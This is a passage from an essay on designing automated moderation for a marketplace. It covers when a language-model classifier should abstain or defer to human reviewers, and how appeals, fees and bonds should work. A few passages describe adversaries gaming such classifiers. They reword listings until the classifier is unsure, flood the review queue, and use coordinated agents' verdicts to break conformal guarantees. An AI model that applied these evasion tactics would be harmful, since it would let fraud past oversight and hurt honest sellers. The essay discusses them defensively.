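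A marketplace could therefore use secret signals to choose which sellers to examine, and base its rulings only on evidence it is willing to disclose. The lamp firm would learn what its shipping file contained, though it might never learn why the marketplace looked at it. This won't work for every case, because the signals may be the only evidence against a network of fake accounts, and a marketplace that could never act on them would let a lot of fraud through.

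The earlier boycott example gives a rough idea of how much cheats can adapt before deterrence fails. There, the threat of a boycott deterred cheating as long as the catch rate exceeded the false-flag rate by about 51 percentage points. A classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of honest conduct could therefore lose about 42 points of its catch rate to better-informed cheats before deterrence failed. A classifier with the weakest rates that Majumdar and colleagues measured, 58% and 3.5%, could lose only about 3. The objection is therefore strongest for poor classifiers, which also make the most mistakes that honest sellers need reasons to correct.

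Vagueness also harms honest sellers. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer that got no explanation for other agents' refusals mostly failed to work out the rule it was breaking. Secrecy about a rule tends to hurt the lamp firm more than a professional fraudster, who can learn the rule by trial and error across fifty accounts. The firm has one account and loses its customers on the first mistake. An interface that answered unlimited queries about hypothetical conduct would change this, because a fraudster could then find out exactly what the rule allows without risking any accounts. Limiting the number of queries seems a better response than giving vaguer reasons to people the classifier has already ruled against.

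## When should a classifier decline to decide?

If the marketplace's classifier returns "forbidden" in 12 of 20 runs on the lamp firm's file, the marketplace can publish the label and say that the ruling was close, or it can publish nothing and ask a person to decide. Researchers call it abstention when a classifier declines to rule, and deferral when the case goes to another decision-maker, usually a human reviewer.

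### The cheapest of three options

The standard rule for when to abstain goes back to C.-K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise characters and in 1970 worked out the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. The rule picks whichever option has the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the conduct is forbidden, and suppose that a false flag costs 20, a miss costs 50 and a review costs 2. These figures are invented, and they assume for now that reviewers are always right. The marketplace has three options:

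- Labelling the conduct forbidden costs 20 × (1 − *p*) on average, because the label is wrong only if the conduct was permitted.
- Labelling it permitted costs 50 × *p*.
- Referring it to a reviewer costs 2.

Suppose *p* is the probability that the conduct is forbidden, and the loss is 20 for a wrong "forbidden", 50 for a wrong "permitted" and 2 for a review. "Forbidden" has a lower expected loss than a review when 20 × (1 − *p*) is less than 2, so when *p* is above 0.9. "Permitted" has a lower expected loss than a review when 50 × *p* is less than 2, so when *p* is below 0.04. The classifier should refer everything in between for review. At *p* = 0.6, for example, the expected loss is 8 for "forbidden", 30 for "permitted" and 2 for a review.

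Without reviewers, the marketplace would need a single cut-off at *p* = 20/70, or about 0.29, where the two labels cost the same. It would then condemn some sellers who were probably innocent, because a miss costs so much more than a false flag. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier only has to place *p* on the correct side of each threshold for the rule to work, so estimates of 0.93 and 0.99 lead to the same label.

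The result also depends on whose losses count. The cost of 20 for a false flag includes the lamp firm's lost customers. If the marketplace counts only its own lost fees, say 1, a "forbidden" label never costs it more than 1, so paying 2 for a review never makes sense. It would label everything with *p* above about 0.02 as forbidden. Companies do calculate this way. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, a study mostly by staff of the firm Zefr, estimated the cost of a moderation error from the customers a business would lose over it.

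### How many cases to refer

A marketplace can use past rulings to estimate how much abstention would reduce its classifier's errors. It sorts the rulings by the classifier's confidence, sets aside progressively more of the least confident ones for referral, and plots the error rate on the rest against the share of cases the classifier still decides (its coverage). If the classifier's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the curve is flat.

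*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) plots such curves for six open models, using about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Qwen2.5-32B got 13.6% wrong when it decided every item, and 4.4% when it decided only the half on which it was most confident. Gemma-2-9B went from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo-2-7B improved only from about 32% to 24.7%, so a marketplace using it would pay people to review half its cases and still get about a quarter of the others wrong. All six models are older and smaller than the best now available.

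Few marketplaces can refer as many cases as the cost rule recommends. *Bounded abstention*, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) credits to Pietraszek, minimises the cost of errors while keeping referrals below a fixed share. In practice, the marketplace can raise the price it puts on a review until the referrals fit the reviewers' working day:

| Price put on a review | Label permitted if *p* is below | Label forbidden if *p* is above |
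|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 14.3 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

When the penalty for referring a case is 14.3, the classifier sends no cases to human review. A busy marketplace with a penalty this high will automatically rule against a seller at *p* = 0.7, even though a person would have reviewed the same case in a quieter week. Unless the marketplace records the thresholds in force, the statement of reasons would be the same in both weeks.

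### Where the reviewer does better

Chow's rule gives every review the same value, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer, which trains a model to account for this, dates from Madras and colleagues' *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) showed how to use samples of a human expert's decisions to train two components together, one that predicts the label and one that decides whether to hand the case over. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) treats deferral as one more label the model can choose. The penalty for choosing it is the expert's expected error plus a further amount.

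Suppose every error carries a loss of 20, each referral to a reviewer adds a loss of 2, and the classifier is 80% sure in two disputes. Letting it decide either one has an expected loss of 4. In a dispute over shipping times, the reviewer can check the courier's log and is right 98% of the time, so referral has an expected loss of 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 and is the better choice. In a dispute over claims about a lamp's wiring, a reviewer with no training in electronics is right 75% of the time, so referral has an expected loss of 2 + 5 = 7, which is worse than letting the classifier decide. Chow's rule would refer both disputes because the classifier is equally unsure about them.

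Reviewer errors also narrow the range of cases worth referring. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers get 10% of all cases wrong. With the costs from the first example, only cases with probabilities between about 0.09 and 0.70 are then worth referring, compared with 0.04 to 0.90 if reviewers make no errors.

Lykouris and Weng (2024) note in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that people review only the posts that the algorithm selects for them. A marketplace therefore gets data on how well its reviewers judge the cases it already refers to them, but little on how well they would judge the others.

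### What a language model's confidence is worth

The thresholds of 0.04 and 0.9 make sense only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are forbidden. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are substantially wrong.

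Language models tend to be overconfident. Hu found this in all six general-purpose models. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text on 142,658 online comments, each of which several people had rated as toxic or not. On a random sample of ordinary traffic, when the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of the raters agreed. Yadav also compared the model with 14 frontier models, whose average gap between stated probability and outcome ranged from 0.05 to 0.19. That comparison used only 56 comments, so the ranking is unreliable.

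Calibration is fairly easy to repair. Hu fitted a single number per model that pulls all of its probabilities towards 50%, which cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The correction didn't change any labels or the ranking of cases by confidence. It therefore helps a marketplace that uses fixed thresholds, but not one that sends its 3,000 least certain cases to reviewers each day, because the same cases would be sent.

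A model's confidence can also be fairly well calibrated but useless for ranking its judgements by how likely they are to be right. In *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), models judged which of two chatbot answers people preferred. When Llama-3.1-70B stated its confidence in words, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one benchmark was 0.10, compared with 0.19 for the probability it internally assigned to its answer. But given one right and one wrong judgement, the stated confidence was higher for the right one only 48% of the time, no better than a coin toss, compared with 74% for the internal probability.

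A correction fitted on one mix of cases can also mislead on another. Suppose the marketplace calibrates its classifier on a test set in which half the conduct is forbidden, as in Hu's benchmark, and then uses it on traffic in which only 1% is forbidden. If forbidden conduct looks the same in both, a probability of 0.9 on the test set corresponds to about 0.08 in real traffic. Under the cost rule, the marketplace would refer the case, but if it forgot to adjust the probability, it would label the seller's conduct forbidden.

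The letters assigned to the answers can also affect whether a model flags too much or too little. Hu found that swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed this tendency in four tests, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. Rewording the instructions left it unchanged in 11 of 12 tests.

Models also often pick a wrong answer when none of the available answers is right. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on 5,314 passages from American court opinions, asking them to choose among five descriptions of what a cited case had decided or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct description with a wrong one. Six language models still picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of these altered items, and four models that return probabilities did so in 30% to 61%. The most cautious of those four, Jev, also wrongly chose "none" on 26% of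 the items that did have a correct description, compared with under 8% for every language model. A marketplace would have the same problem if it asked a model which clause a listing breaks when the listing breaks none.

### Better measures of doubt

Running the classifier several times detects rulings that could easily have gone either way, but it misses errors the model makes every time. The model that Yadav tested gave almost identical probabilities on five repeats, including for comments where it was confident and the raters were split. Hu found that agreement between five answers was a weaker guide to errors than the probability the model assigned to a single answer.

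Changing something between the runs works better. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) asked a model the same question five times, each time showing it examples of a different person's judgements, and averaged the results. For GPT-4-turbo, this cut the calibration gap from 0.22 to 0.10 on one test. Badshah and colleagues instead asked twice, with the two answers in opposite orders. Their method separated right judgements from wrong ones better than Jung's in all six comparisons, which covered the two smallest of their four models. Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a second model agreed, which halved the wrong citations. A comparable check for the marketplace might present the seller's evidence before the buyer's complaint, then reverse the order.

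A marketplace can also train a second, smaller model to predict when the classifier will be wrong. Bachar and colleagues fed such a predictor the classifier's internal probabilities, its stated confidence and a code for "inconclusive" answers. On English texts moderated by GPT-4o-mini, never asking a human cost $127. Referring cases on the internal probabilities alone cost at least $132, more than using no reviewers, because it sent 331 of roughly 900 cases to people. The trained predictor sent 148 and brought the cost down to $38. On videos in 12 languages, it helped some classifiers a lot and others not at all. In this study a review cost 64% as much as an error, compared with 4% or 10% in the worked example above. With reviews that expensive, a classifier should refer a case only if its answer is probably wrong, so the savings may not carry over to a marketplace with cheap reviews or very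 costly errors.

Gains from abstaining need to be checked on new cases. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used a panel of model judgements to predict which version would win an A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions), and abstained when the vote was close. It reports that a pre-planned test on held-out cases showed how easily these gains can fail to transfer.

### Conformal prediction and its condition

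A measure of doubt doesn't by itself promise a particular error rate. Jung and colleagues added such a promise by choosing the cut-off with a statistical test on cases that people had already judged. Conformal prediction also gives one, if a condition holds. In its usual form it returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. A classifier whose set contains both "permitted" and "forbidden" should abstain. Badshah and colleagues use a related method that directly limits errors among the cases decided. If the marketplace wants at most 10% of them to be wrong, it would proceed like this:

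1. It collects past cases for which it knows the right answer.
2. The classifier rules on each case and gives it a score for doubt.
3. For every possible cut-off on that score, the marketplace counts the cases below it and the errors among them.
4. It keeps the loosest cut-off at which the number of errors is at most 10% of the cases decided, minus one. With 200 cases decided, that allows 19 errors.
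5. If no cut-off passes, the classifier abstains on everything.

Subtracting one error makes room for the next case, whose right answer nobody knows yet.

In tests on three sets of chatbot comparisons, the error rate among decided cases was between 9.7% and 9.9%, as the method is designed to ensure. The share of cases decided ranged from 25% for the weakest model on the hardest set to 98% for a stronger model on an easier one. With a 5% error limit, the models decided only 2% to 7% of the cases on the hardest set, so a strict limit can leave people to decide nearly everything.

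The method assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. That assumption held in these tests because the researchers split each set at random. It would often fail on a marketplace, for example when the rules change, a new product becomes popular or dishonest sellers adapt. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites work finding that such guarantees fail after a shift unless someone verifies them again.

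An opponent can also cause the shift. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), models answered questions after seeing other AI agents' answers. When the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, the promised set contained the right answer 74% of the time instead of 90%, though the question hadn't changed. If buyers' agents can add verdicts to the lamp firm's file, a competitor running several such agents could make the classifier confidently wrong.

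Even when the condition holds, a guarantee about the overall error rate can be nearly worthless. If 1% of actions are forbidden, a classifier that calls everything "permitted" is wrong 1% of the time, which satisfies a 10% limit. The marketplace should calibrate its "forbidden" rulings separately, so that the guarantee limits the share of published "forbidden" labels that are false. It also needs a separate limit on forbidden actions that the classifier misses.

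### Unclear facts and unsettled rules

A classifier can give the lamp firm a *p* of 0.5 because facts are missing, for instance if the courier's file has a gap in the relevant week. It can also do so when the facts are complete but the rule is unclear. Suppose the firm promises dispatch within 24 hours, receives an order on the eve of a public holiday, and hands over the parcel 40 hours later. The marketplace has never decided whether holidays count toward the 24 hours.

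Collection receipts would fill the gap in the file, but more evidence can't settle whether the holiday counts. Some of the marketplace's 61 reviewers would count it and others wouldn't, so two firms with identical records could receive opposite labels. Somebody with authority over the rule has to settle the question for everyone. A single decision also usually takes less work. If 400 listings raise the question, one decision might take as much work as fifty reviews, compared with 400 reviews if each listing is handled separately.

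Bachar and colleagues let their classifier answer "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" as well as "yes" or "no". They propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with inconclusive definitions to update the guidelines. Removing the two inconclusive answers noticeably raised costs for two of Google's Gemini models. This shows that these answers help predict errors, but not that the models chose the right one.

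The marketplace could check a model's choice by rerunning the classifier on invented, complete files. If it confidently outputs "permitted" when receipts show a prompt handover and "forbidden" when they show a late one, only the facts are missing. If its confidence is still low with a complete file, the rule is probably unclear, or the model misinterprets it.

Low confidence alone may not show where the rules are unsettled. In Yadav's study, the model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments on which raters disagreed most. The model was often confident about sarcasm and coded language, which divided the raters. It worked much better to ask the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment contained a threat or an insult, and measure how undecided it was across the answers. Given one comment that divided the raters and one that didn't, this measure ranked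 the divisive one higher 75% of the time. But it was no better than random selection at reducing the harm from errors, and it lost its advantage on a second dataset about hate speech, where the narrower questions didn't fit the new definition. The abstentions in Jung and colleagues' study did match what people considered subjective, but their measure imitated several people's judgements from the start.

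A marketplace that refers only the cases where mistakes would be serious may therefore never notice the question about holidays. It needs another way to find such questions, such as regularly giving the same cases to several reviewers and sending the ones they disagree on to whoever maintains the rule. Some of the disagreement will come from reviewers' mistakes, and neither this method nor Yadav's measure can separate those from real ambiguity.

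### Confident errors, long queues and deliberate ambiguity

Abstention does not solve the lamp firm's original problem. The shipping file looks complete and shows every parcel leaving four days late, so even a well-calibrated classifier would give a high *p* and label the firm without review. Overconfidence makes such errors more common. If the classifier reports 0.97, the expected cost of the label appears to be 0.6, but if only 49% of such conduct is actually forbidden, the expected cost is about 10, five times the cost of a review. The marketplace can detect overconfidence by having people check a random sample of confident rulings. With 50 checks a day, they would find about 45 errors a month if 3% of these rulings were wrong and about 15 if 1% were. These checks would also provide some of the data that Lykouris and Weng say is missing.

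Learning to defer usually assumes that the expert answers immediately. In Lykouris and Weng's model, reviewers have limited capacity, so cases can pile up. Suppose the marketplace's reviewers can handle 3,000 cases a day and normally receive 2,700. If a bug doubles the referrals for one week, the backlog reaches 16,800 cases. A case that joins the queue at the end of that week waits more than five days, and the reviewers need eight weeks to clear the backlog with their spare capacity. The marketplace could avoid the backlog by raising the threshold for referring cases during the bug, but the classifier would then make more errors. The better choice depends partly on what happens to a seller's listings while the case waits.

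If sellers can keep trading during that wait, dishonest ones have a reason to make their cases look hard. A fraudster could keep rewording a phrase like "usually leaves our warehouse network within a day" until a similar classifier returned a probability near 0.5. He could also post thousands of such listings to fill the queue, delaying every ruling or forcing the marketplace to refer a narrower range of cases. Research on this is at an early stage. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites several papers on the adversarial robustness of learning to defer, one of them from 2025, but those papers don't establish how often sellers or their agents do this in practice.

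The marketplace could limit how many of one seller's listings can be in the queue at once, and review a few of them before ruling on the rest. It could also require sellers to state dispatch times in hours, so that vague promises clearly break the rules. Treating frequent referrals as evidence of guilt would be a mistake, because an honest firm that sells something unusual will also produce cases the classifier hasn't seen.

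## How should an appeal be designed?

Abstention won't bring the lamp firm's case to a reviewer, so the firm itself has to appeal, which means asking someone with the power to change the ruling to decide the case again. The designer of the procedure has to choose who may file, how much money or effort filing takes, what happens to the label in the meantime, who decides the appeal and what a reversal changes. These choices affect one another. For example, if the marketplace lifts the label during an appeal, deceptive sellers have more reason to file.

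### Who may file, and by when

The labelled firm should be able to appeal, and so should a buyer whose complaint the classifier wrongly rejected. The Oversight Board, a body of outside members that Meta created to review its decisions about posts, similarly accepts appeals from either the person who posted the content or someone who reported it, once they have used up Meta's own appeals (Oversight Board bylaws, 2025).

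People who report violations that a model missed need a formal route because informal complaints depend on whom they know. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta identified the threats only after she complained to employees she knew.

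The bylaws also exclude some of the people who most need a review. Users can't bring cases about spam or about content posted through Facebook's marketplace, so a seller in the lamp firm's position couldn't file one. Anyone filing must also have an active Facebook or Instagram account, which is a problem for a user whose only account Meta has disabled.

A user has 15 days from Meta's final decision to appeal to the Board, while users have at least six months to complain to a platform under the Digital Services Act. With a short deadline, records are fresher and trading partners learn sooner whether a ruling is final. But the deadline is fair only if it starts when the firm receives the reasons. Otherwise, the lamp firm could lose two weeks finding out why its orders had stopped.

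Reviewers also need deadlines. The Board has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within 90 days of announcing the selection. Meta then has seven days to act. An appeal filed on the last permitted day could take about 200 days, on top of the time Meta spent on its own review. Expedited cases take at most 30 days, but Meta must request or consent to that procedure.

### Fees and bonds

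In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the economist Steven Shavell gives the standard explanation of why the losing party starts an appeal. He argues that disappointed litigants often know whether the first decision was wrong. If they can choose to appeal, the higher tribunal spends its time on the cases most likely to contain errors, which may be cheaper than making every first decision more carefully. The argument works only if people with good cases are more willing to file than people with bad ones.

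Suppose a label costs a seller 100, and reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong labels they examine and 20% of the right ones. An appeal is then worth 80 on average to a wrongly labelled seller and 20 to a rightly labelled one. If filing is free, both will appeal. At any fee between 20 and 80, only the wrongly labelled seller gains by filing.

The marketplace could instead ask for a bond, which it returns if the appeal succeeds and keeps if the appeal fails. A wrongly labelled seller loses the bond 20% of the time, so filing pays as long as a fifth of the bond is less than 80, meaning a bond below 400. A rightly labelled seller loses it 80% of the time, so filing stops paying once the bond exceeds 25. Any bond between 25 and 400 therefore separates the two groups. It also costs honest sellers less:

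| Average gain from appealing | Wrongly labelled seller | Rightly labelled seller |
|---|---|---|
| Free filing | 80 | 20 |
| Fee of 50 | 30 | −30 |
| Bond of 100 | 60 | −60 |

A marketplace with an accurate classifier has the most to gain from requiring a bond. At the 91% precision that Meta reports for Facebook, 90 of every 1,000 flags are wrong. If everyone appeals, reviewers clear 72 of the 90 honest sellers and 182 of the 910 deceptive ones, so 72% of the reversals are mistakes. With a bond of 100, only the honest sellers appeal, and reviewers clear the same 72. The other 18 keep the label and lose their bond, so the marketplace should refund it if later evidence clears them.

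### Where the price stops working

A fixed bond works only when sellers have similar amounts at stake. A bond of 100 deters deceptive sellers but not honest ones if the label would cost them between 25 and 400. An honest hobbyist who stands to lose 10 won't risk the bond even with an 80% chance of winning. A large seller who stands to lose 10,000 will risk it even if guilty, since a 20% chance of winning is worth 2,000. The marketplace could set each bond in proportion to the seller's recent sales, such as at half the loss expected from the label.

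A firm that has just lost its customers may not have the cash for even a well-chosen bond. The marketplace could take the bond out of future sales or waive it for small sellers. In some cases it should pay people to appeal. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives the general condition. If only the wrongly judged are to appeal, the total cost of appealing must lie between what an appeal is worth to them and what it is worth to someone rightly judged. If collecting receipts and writing the appeal costs the lamp firm 90 in lost working time, it won't file for an expected gain of 80. A subsidy of 20 would cut its cost to 70, so it would file, but a seller who expects to gain only 20 still would not.

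Inaccurate reviewers narrow the range of prices that work. If they reverse 55% of wrong labels and 45% of correct ones, the fee must fall between 45 and 55, and the bond between about 82 and 122. If they do no better than chance, no price can deter appeals against correct labels without also deterring appeals against wrong ones. The lamp firm is in this position if its reviewer sees only the shipping file, because in that file it looks exactly like a seller that ships late.

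When writing an appeal took an afternoon, the effort deterred many people with hopeless cases. An AI agent can write one in seconds, so even a 20% chance of success is worth pursuing, and the agent can file again with different wording after each defeat. Five independent attempts, each with a 20% chance, would succeed at least once 67% of the time. The marketplace can allow one appeal per ruling or charge a bond for every attempt. Agents also help honest sellers who previously lacked the time or money to appeal, so charging for each filing is better than banning software-written appeals.

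If a price on appeals worked perfectly, only wrongly labelled sellers would file. A reviewer could then reverse every ruling without reading the file, and deceptive sellers would start filing too. Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell for assuming that judges infer nothing from a person's decision to appeal. Shavell replied that teachers of civil procedure thought it would look unseemly, and might even be a reversible error, for a judge to cite that decision as a reason. A reviewing model needs a technical safeguard instead, because if the marketplace trained it on past appeals that mostly succeeded, it could learn to favour appellants whatever the file contains. The marketplace could check for this by sending the model some cases in which it knows the label was right.

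### Choosing cases instead of charging for them

A tribunal can also screen cases itself. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) compares a full appeal with a cheaper preliminary review, in which the court looks briefly at a case and decides whether to hear it. In Shavell's example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. After the preliminary review, the court estimates the chance of reversal at either 10% or 90%, and it hears only the cases with a 90% chance.

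If the initial chance of reversal is 50%, going straight to a full appeal brings a net benefit of $25,000. Starting with a preliminary review brings $42,500, because the court avoids the cost of a full appeal in the half of cases that turn out to be weak. In this example, a preliminary review is best when the initial chance of reversal is between 23% and 69%. Below that range the case should end, and above it the appellant should go straight to a full appeal. Shavell would let appellants choose, since they know something about their chances and would often prefer the cheaper route. He reports that about three-quarters of first-level appeals in the United States fail.

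An appellant may file an appeal that isn't worth its total cost, because they don't pay the other side's costs or the court's. If the appellant pays $40,000 of the $100,000 cost, filing is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 16% chance of winning, but the appeal is worth its full cost only above 40%. Shavell thinks higher fees could correct this, but acknowledges that they conflict with the view that everyone should have fair access to appeals.

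A marketplace could use a language model for the preliminary review at almost no cost. But if that model reads the same rule and file as the classifier, it will often reject the appeals that most need human review, including the lamp firm's. A safer design would let the model grant appeals in clear cases and send the rest to a person, at least until checks show that its rejections are reliable.

The Oversight Board doesn't charge users to file appeals, so it has to choose which ones to hear. A committee of at least three members decides by majority vote. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) says that the Board gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public discourse or raise important questions about Meta's policies. This is a sensible way to find bad rules, but an appeal over a misdated scan in a small firm's file would almost never qualify.

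The selection does correct some ordinary errors by accident, because Meta sometimes reviews a shortlisted case again and reverses its decision. It had done so around 80 times by February 2023, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* (2023). Meta reversed these decisions only after the Board drew its attention to them, so there are probably many similar errors among the appeals that the committee passed over. In Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025), the digital-rights campaigner Jan Penfrat says effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster".

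Bodies that take individual cases have to handle large numbers of them. Appeals Centre Europe (2026), one of the outside bodies that users can turn to under the Digital Services Act, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. More than half were eligible, and it received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

### The label during the appeal

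The marketplace must also decide whether its label stays up while it considers the appeal. On average, suspending it is better if

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *D*,

where *q* is the chance that the label is wrong, *H* is what an honest seller loses each day under the label and *D* is the harm a deceptive seller does each day without it. If *H* is 50 and *D* is 10, the marketplace should suspend the label whenever *q* is above about 17%. A good bond raises *q*, because people with bad cases stay away.

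But suspending a label during an appeal also makes filing more attractive. Suppose it saves the appellant 30 of the 100 that the label would cost, whatever the result. An appeal is then worth 44 to a rightly labelled seller instead of 20, because the seller saves the 30 and has a one-in-five chance of saving the other 70. A fee of 30 would deter this seller without suspension but not with it, and a bond would have to exceed 55 instead of 25. A marketplace that suspends labels should therefore charge a larger bond or decide appeals very quickly.

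Meta doesn't have to restore a post while the Oversight Board considers it. The bylaws let the company make interim decisions on disputed content, although the Board's final decision binds it. By contrast, under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder who disputes a charge in time doesn't have to pay the disputed amount during the investigation, and the card company can't try to collect it. Suspension costs the company little because it can still collect the money later if the charge was correct, whereas a buyer who has paid a fraudulent seller may never get the money back.

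The marketplace could make its own case more like the credit card one by replacing the label with "under appeal" and holding each buyer's payment until the lamp arrives. It could also tell buyers' agents that orders placed during this period don't count as a failure to enforce the rules, so that they could keep trading. A deceptive seller would then do much less harm, so *D* would fall, and the lamp firm would keep most of its customers. Withholding payments would still strain a firm with little cash, so the marketplace should release each payment as soon as the courier confirms delivery.

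### New evidence

Some courts limit new evidence on appeal because the parties already had a chance to present it at trial. The lamp firm had no such chance, so the marketplace has no good reason to reject its collection receipts. Without them, no fee or bond can distinguish the firm from a seller that really was late (see the arithmetic above). A reviewer can reduce the risk of forgery by asking the courier for its log directly.

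The firm may also need evidence that only the marketplace holds. Some researchers propose that affected people, not only the company that runs an automated system, should be able to rerun it on altered facts before going to court. The lamp firm could then rerun the system with different scan dates.

The Oversight Board invites people who file appeals to explain in writing why Meta was wrong. Its panels can consult outside specialists and ask Meta for more information, but Meta can refuse for several reasons, including if it judges that the Board doesn't reasonably need the information. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, Meta answered all the Board's questions. The account holder gave no statement because Meta had referred the case and he hadn't appealed. The Board upheld the ban without hearing from him, even though it recommended that platforms accept written reasons for appeals.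 Many of the more than 750 public comments came from users who said they couldn't appeal a ban at all or never learned the reason for it.

Appeals Centre Europe has a stronger response to missing evidence. If a platform doesn't supply the content in dispute, the user wins by default. This gives platforms a reason to cooperate, but the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that they still don't provide the content in the vast majority of cases about account suspensions. A default win doesn't show whether the original ruling was right, and it helps a deceptive seller as much as an honest one. It makes most sense when only the platform has the evidence and could easily hand it over.

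### Who decides, and whether they start afresh

If the same model decides the appeal on the same file, it will usually repeat a confident mistake. A different model might catch a misreading of "dispatched", but it would be misled by the same depot scan. A human reviewer can phone the courier, but won't if they have only ten seconds per case.

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of seven about 97%. But if a misleading file leaves each reviewer only 40% likely to be right, a majority vote of three is right about 35% of the time and a majority vote of seven about 29%, so adding reviewers makes a wrong decision more likely.

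Some systems send each appeal to a larger panel. Kleros, an arbitration service that runs on a blockchain, draws its jurors at random from people who have deposited its digital token. Each appeal roughly doubles the panel, from three jurors to seven and then to fifteen. The fee also rises because there are more jurors to pay, which discourages repeated appeals. Other people can contribute to a party's appeal fee and share in the reward if that side wins, which helps a party with a strong case but no money.

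Jurors gain tokens when they vote with the majority and lose tokens when they don't. This rewards careful reading if jurors expect others to read carefully too. But a juror who notices that the scan came from a depot may still vote against the lamp firm if she expects the others to miss this.

GenLayer, a newer blockchain project, uses panels of computers that each consult a language model. One computer proposes a ruling and the others vote on whether to accept it. A party who disagrees can post a bond to bring in a larger panel. Using models is cheaper than paying people, but the models may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. Using models from different developers, and hiding earlier votes from new panel members, would make their mistakes more independent. People who hold either project's tokens stand to gain if more disputes arrive, so the number of disputes handled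 isn't good evidence that the rulings are correct.

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that parties argue on documents alone. The software drafts an award, and a human arbitrator checks it and can change it before issuing the final version. American courts set aside arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, so parties have to rely mostly on this check, rather than a later appeal, to correct errors. AAA-ICDR earns fees from the service, so its claims of faster and cheaper decisions would be best tested by an independent comparison with ordinary arbitration.

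An arbitrator who starts with a draft may accept too much of it. Appeal courts often defer to a trial judge's findings of fact because the judge heard the witnesses. That reason doesn't apply to a classifier, which had no evidence the reviewer can't see. The marketplace's reviewers should therefore decide afresh on the facts and on how the rule applies to them. The lamp firm would lose if a reviewer asked only whether the ruling was reasonable given the shipping file.

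Questions the rule doesn't settle, such as whether a public holiday counts towards the 24 hours, are the exception. The reviewer should send these to whoever maintains the rule, as with deferred cases.

### What a reversal changes

When a firm's appeal succeeds, the marketplace should remove the label and notify everyone who relied on it. Buyers' agents may have saved the old label, so the marketplace needs a log of who looked it up. The marketplace should also compensate the firm for lost sales where it can, because the customers may not come back.

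An appeal is a weaker remedy if the platform can ignore the ruling. Appeals Centre Europe's decisions don't bind platforms, and RTÉ reports that by the end of August 2025 Meta had implemented about half of them in the cases where it responded. The Oversight Board's decisions bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law, and Meta must publish its response. But the Board's policy recommendations aren't binding, so it can order Meta to restore a post without changing the rule used to remove it.

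Meta also controls much of the procedure that restrains it. Its grant to the trust that funds the Oversight Board is irrevocable, and nobody can remove members over their content decisions. But Meta appoints the trustees and decides on future funding. It can amend the rules on who may file an appeal after consulting the Board and getting the consent of managers who are themselves trustees.

Paying compensation would give the marketplace a reason to improve its first rulings. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of appeal leads adjudicators to make better decisions, even when few appeals take place. Other economists have modelled the opposite effect, in which adjudicators make less effort because an appeal might catch their mistakes. The threat of reversal doesn't directly affect a classifier, so any such effect has to work through the company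 that runs it. The marketplace has little reason to fix the depot scans if a reversal costs it nothing.

Reversals can also improve later rulings. After an Oversight Board decision, Meta looks for identical posts in a similar context and acts on them where it judges that it has the capacity. The Board suggests reading its earlier decisions when preparing a case. A classifier that works from written rules can use a precedent as soon as someone adds it to the rule text, without retraining. Before using the new text, the marketplace should test it on old cases to catch unintended changes.

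Retraining on appeal results is riskier. In the worked example with 2,930 flags a day, a good bond leads the 1,980 wrongly flagged sellers to appeal, and reviewers reverse 1,584 of the rulings. The other 396 cases would train the classifier to treat honest conduct as forbidden. Unless buyers can appeal too, the 50 violations the classifier misses never reach reviewers, so every reversal would push it towards permitting more. The random checks of confident rulings described earlier would give it a more balanced set of examples.

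Some reversals shouldn't become training examples. If the classifier learned from the lamp firm's successful appeal that a four-day gap is acceptable, it would start missing sellers who are late. The first scan may not show the handover, so the marketplace should correct the courier data instead. But if the classifier misread "dispatched", the marketplace should add the case to the training set or the rule text.

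### Fixed rules or open standards
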